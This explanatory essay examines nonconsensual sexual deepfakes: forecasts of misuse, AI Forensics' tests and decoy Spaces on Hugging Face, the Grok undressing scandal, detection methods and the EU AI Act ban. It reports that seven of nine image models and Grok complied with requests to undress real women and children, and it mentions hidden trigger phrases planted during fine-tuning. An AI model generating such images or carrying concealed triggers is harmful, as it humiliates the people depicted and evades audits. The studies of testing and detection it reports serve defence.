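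Ignorance therefore does the most damage when a whole category of misuse is missing from the list. This can happen because the model has an ability nobody suspected, or because people find a harmful use for an ability everybody knew about. Studying the model could help in the first case but hardly in the second, since the harm often depends on facts outside the model. For example, a realistic portrait of a chief executive is harmless in an annual report, but a fraudster could also use it. Even a complete list of a generator's abilities would not show who would use them, against whom, or whether anyone would be fooled.

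### What people foresaw

Nobody had to predict sexual deepfakes, because they were the first deepfakes. In December 2017, Reddit users were already using a face-swap program to make fake nude pictures of famous women. Apps that "undress" a person in a photograph had appeared by 2019, when journalists now at the news site 404 Media first reported on them, according to the site's *NUCA Camera Turns Every Photo Into a Nude*.

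Researchers did anticipate fraud and political deception. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers, looked about five years ahead. Its scenarios included realistic fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and it warned that criminals could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. It supported the forecast with a row of computer-generated faces from 2014 to 2017, each more convincing than the last. Extending that trend did not require knowing how a GAN represents a face.

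Both predictions came true fairly quickly. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes reported that criminals had imitated a German executive's voice, apparently with voice-cloning software, to get about €220,000 from a British energy company. The Hong Kong video call with fake officials five years later was a more elaborate version of the same trick. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. By 2026, every image tool the Brennan Center tried produced at least some deceptive election material.

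*Deep Fakes*, a 2018 paper by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, covered even more kinds of harm, including sexual exploitation, blackmail and interference in elections. They also described what they called the liar's dividend, in which a guilty person dismisses a genuine recording as a fake. They found this harm by thinking about how people behave when they know that convincing fakes exist. Nobody could find it by inspecting a generator, because it doesn't require the generator to make anything.

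A fair assessment of the forecasts would count predicted dangers that never arrived as well as successful warnings, which are easy to pick out afterwards. The forecasts also included little about how common each misuse would be or who would suffer most. The 2018 report's scenarios did not include sexual images, even though the Reddit pictures had appeared two months earlier.

Technical researchers had a similar blind spot. *Position*, by Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, reviewed highly cited work on deepfakes and found that the proposed technical remedies almost entirely ignored sexual images made without consent. Most were ways to tell real pictures from fake ones. Such tools can expose a forged speech, but they do little for a woman whose colleagues are passing round a fake nude picture of her, since the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. This misuse was already happening,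 and a better theory of diffusion models would not have drawn the researchers' attention to it.

The categories also overlap more than forecasters expected. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. It found live manipulated images of only eight of them, all women. Many of the others had a page that paired their name or portrait with a link to an undressing tool, or had left only traces in search results.

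### Undressing requests on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. It also hosts Spaces, pages where anyone can run a model in a browser without installing it. In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published *Unmoderated by Design*, a study of these pages by Bouchaud and Semenzin.

The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The review covered only the code written by each Space's author, so it could have missed a refusal trained into the model.

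Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that came first in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, undisguised request to undress that person. Seven complied. Press coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, described these as the nine most popular models, but the default ranking sorts by "relevance", which may not be the same as popularity.

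Testers can discover an ability like this by asking the model to use it, without any need for interpretability. If a model complied with a plain request only half the time, ten attempts would all fail about once in a thousand. Sampling can miss rare outputs, which is a serious problem for some kinds of failure but hardly matters here.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up decoy image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. The model classed about 790 (73%) as sexual. About 650 of those (83%), or three in five of all submissions, were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. About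 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a child.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because people who want to remove a background can do it in ChatGPT or Gemini, while people whose requests those products refuse have a reason to look elsewhere. Some users may also have been counted more than once because they reworded a request after the error message. The figure therefore describes traffic to a few unmoderated pages, not the use of image editors in general. The researchers could not tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real. Even at a tenth of the measured rate, though, undressing would be a common request.

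Only 3.6% of the requests were about recognisable people. Early warnings about deepfakes focused on politicians and celebrities, and a developer who blocked a list of famous names would have missed nearly all the people targeted in these requests.

Hugging Face could hardly argue that this harm was unforeseeable, since its own content policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. A letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) called the harm foreseeable and quoted an AI Forensics researcher who described it as "predictable outcomes". AI Forensics objects that the company hosts the tools and leaves each tool's author to decide whether to add any checks. It does not accuse the company of making them.

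### Grok

According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, the largest known case began in late December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok gained the ability to edit pictures on the social network X. Many users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs.

Estimates of the scale vary with what the researchers counted. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the generated images contained people in "minimal attire", a broader category than nudity. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the total at 3 million sexual images, including about 20,000 of children, according to Eunews. Vergnolle (2026),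 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the same organisation for a figure of at least 23,000 images of children. Not all of the 3 million images would be illegal everywhere.

X at first held its users responsible, threatening consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 5 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked X for an explanation, and on 12 January it opened a formal investigation. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reported that the European Commission's spokesman called Grok's sexualized images illegal and disgusting. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's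 *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission also opened its own case in January.

X then announced restrictions, but these did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to Politico reporting cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). In February the Dutch newspaper AD tested a new version of Grok and concluded that it "seems to have removed any kind of restraint or limitation". One result was a video of the lower house of the Dutch parliament giving the Nazi salute, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

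In April X said it prohibited users from making such deepfakes or using its tools to undress real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok's website in June. xAI said it had added safeguards to block explicit deepfakes, and the material disappeared after journalists asked about it.

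Much of the evidence points to product decisions. Undressing apps had been in the news for six years, so the misuse was no surprise. xAI chose to offer a "spicy mode" for explicit content and to put the editor inside a network where users could find photographs of other people and publish the results. Vergnolle adds that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that none mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

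Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her article is an opinion piece that relies partly on newspaper reports and on claims in lawsuits that xAI has yet to answer in court, but her conclusion doesn't depend on all of this evidence. Other companies also lack a complete explanation of their generators, but their chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, refused similar requests, according to press accounts of the AI Forensics study.

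A gap in knowledge may explain part of what happened later. Even a company that sincerely tries to block undressing has to recognise indirect requests, and some will get through, as Gemini's failure with the hijab showed. The pictures on Grok's website in June are weak evidence of this, because users could have made them before the new safeguards. In that case, xAI failed to delete the pictures, not to prevent them. An imperfect filter also would not explain the huge number of pictures in January, since xAI would have had to decide whether to let its generator edit photographs of strangers even if its engineers had known exactly how it draws skin.

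British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists this duty among the subjects of Ofcom's investigation. Such an assessment relies on what people have done with similar tools, which was well documented in January 2026. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October, and the Commission's case remained open in early December, with no ruling yet on whether X should have assessed Grok.

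### Looking inside a model before release

Interpretability can help more with open-weight models, because their developers can't recall a release and have to find any dangerous ability beforehand. An auditor who could read a model's activations might notice an ability that ordinary prompts had missed, like the hidden abilities in Park and colleagues' experiments.

There are also pictures that nobody should produce, even as a test. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) looks for ways to check, without generating any such pictures, whether someone has trained a diffusion model further on them. Testing with prompts might fail anyway, because the person who trained the model could have tied the pictures to a disguised phrase that an auditor would never guess. The paper proposes combining several kinds of evidence, including the model's parameters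 and its numerical representations of prompts. It leaves controlled experiments to future work, so it doesn't yet show that such an audit would succeed.

It is not clear that anyone has used interpretability to find a harmful ability in a large image generator that ordinary testing had missed. Park and colleagues came close, but they had trained their small models themselves and knew which combinations to look for, advantages that an auditor of a commercial model would not have.

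The audit would also be hard to interpret. A model needs a feature for bare skin to draw swimmers, so finding one would not show that the model can undress a particular person. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model lacks it, since the sparse autoencoders of Tinaz and colleagues left a third or more of the variation in activations unexplained. And the audit would apply only to the model as released. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded more than 5,000 models, each designed to recreate a real person's likeness, to Hugging Face after Civitai, another sharing site, had banned them. Inspecting the original generators before anyone customised them would not have revealed who the targets would be.

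Tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems. A 5 August update to the web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make intimate pictures without consent. The prototype identified Spaces on Hugging Face that could. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that a nude picture alone is not enough to fail an app, because people also make sexual images with consent. The software has to check whether the person in the uploaded picture is still identifiable in the result.

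This method doesn't examine the model's internals, and a host could apply it to every new app. It would not find the kind of disguised phrase that the image-free framework paper raises as a concern. Interpretability might therefore help auditors find deliberately hidden abilities and check whether a model can produce material that testers are not allowed to generate. Common misuses are already easy to find.

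### Traces in a finished picture

Partial knowledge of how a generator works helps people detect a fake after it has appeared, because the generator's layers can leave faint traces in its pictures. For example, a layer that doubles the width and height of a picture fills in the new pixels by a fixed rule, which can produce a weak pattern that repeats every two pixels. People can't see this pattern, but software can detect it by breaking the picture into waves of different frequencies.

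*Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (Asnani, Yin and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Michigan State University and Facebook, used such traces to infer a generator's design from a picture it had made. One network estimated the trace, which the paper calls a fingerprint. There were no correct fingerprints to train it on, so the researchers trained it to produce estimates with the properties they expected, which were that a fingerprint would be faint, repetitive, mostly high-frequency and symmetrical when plotted by frequency. A second network used the estimate to predict features of the generator's design, such as its number of layers, and the type of error its training had minimised.

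The researchers trained the system on 1,000 pictures from each of 100 generators and tested it on pictures from other generators. Its predictions were better than random guesses, but far from exact. The fingerprints could also help show that two pictures came from the same source. An investigator might use this to connect fakes posted from different accounts, without knowing how the generator represents a face.

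Most of those generators date from before the rise of diffusion models, and newer designs have made the task harder. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* that diffusion models also leave traces, but that these are much weaker in some models than in others. Detectors trained on GAN images did badly on diffusion images, especially after the compression and resizing that social networks apply. Training on images from one diffusion model helped with closely related models but much less with different ones. These results concern detecting fakes, which is easier than working out the generator's design, and they are four years old, so they include no accuracy figures for 2026 products.

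Knowing a generator's design would also identify fewer culprits than it once did. In 2021 a design might have pointed to one research group's code. Now thousands of customised models can share the design of one open generator, and millions of people use the same few commercial products. Even a perfect estimate of the number of layers would not distinguish between those models or users.

### What the EU ban requires

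Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the Act. It covers realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the rules in either of two cases:

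- Making such material is the intended purpose of the system.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The second case matters most for general-purpose generators, since few of their makers intend them for this use. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished pictures, restricting use, detecting abuse and responding to reports. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. If a system is meant for sexual images, its provider must have a reliable way to collect and prove the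 consent of the people shown.

None of the listed safeguards requires a provider to explain how its model works. Under the preamble, providers may also keep developing the technical capability to make such images. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, Soares (2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï, a Luxembourg data protection official, as saying that the rules concern purpose and use, "not the technology itself".

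A provider probably could not defend itself by arguing that scientists don't understand how its generator works. The legal question is whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable and can be reproduced, and seven of the nine models in the AI Forensics test produced that outcome on a single plain request. Digitally removing a hijab would generally fall outside the ban, because the definition covers nudity and sexual activity. Soares reports that critics raised this example before the vote.

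Better understanding could still help a provider show that its safeguards work. Tests with forbidden requests can establish a low failure rate only for the kinds of request that the provider tried. For child sexual abuse material, the law may not allow the provider to run such tests. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) notes that the exception for authorised testing depends on a defence in national law. A way to examine a model without generating anything would be useful here, if someone can show that it is reliable.

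Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because a provider's duties could depend on whether switching off a filter, or training the model on a few new pictures, counts as a "significant technical modification". The preamble takes a system's release strategy, including open release, into account when describing which corrections are reasonable. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

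Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. On the day the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the Act.
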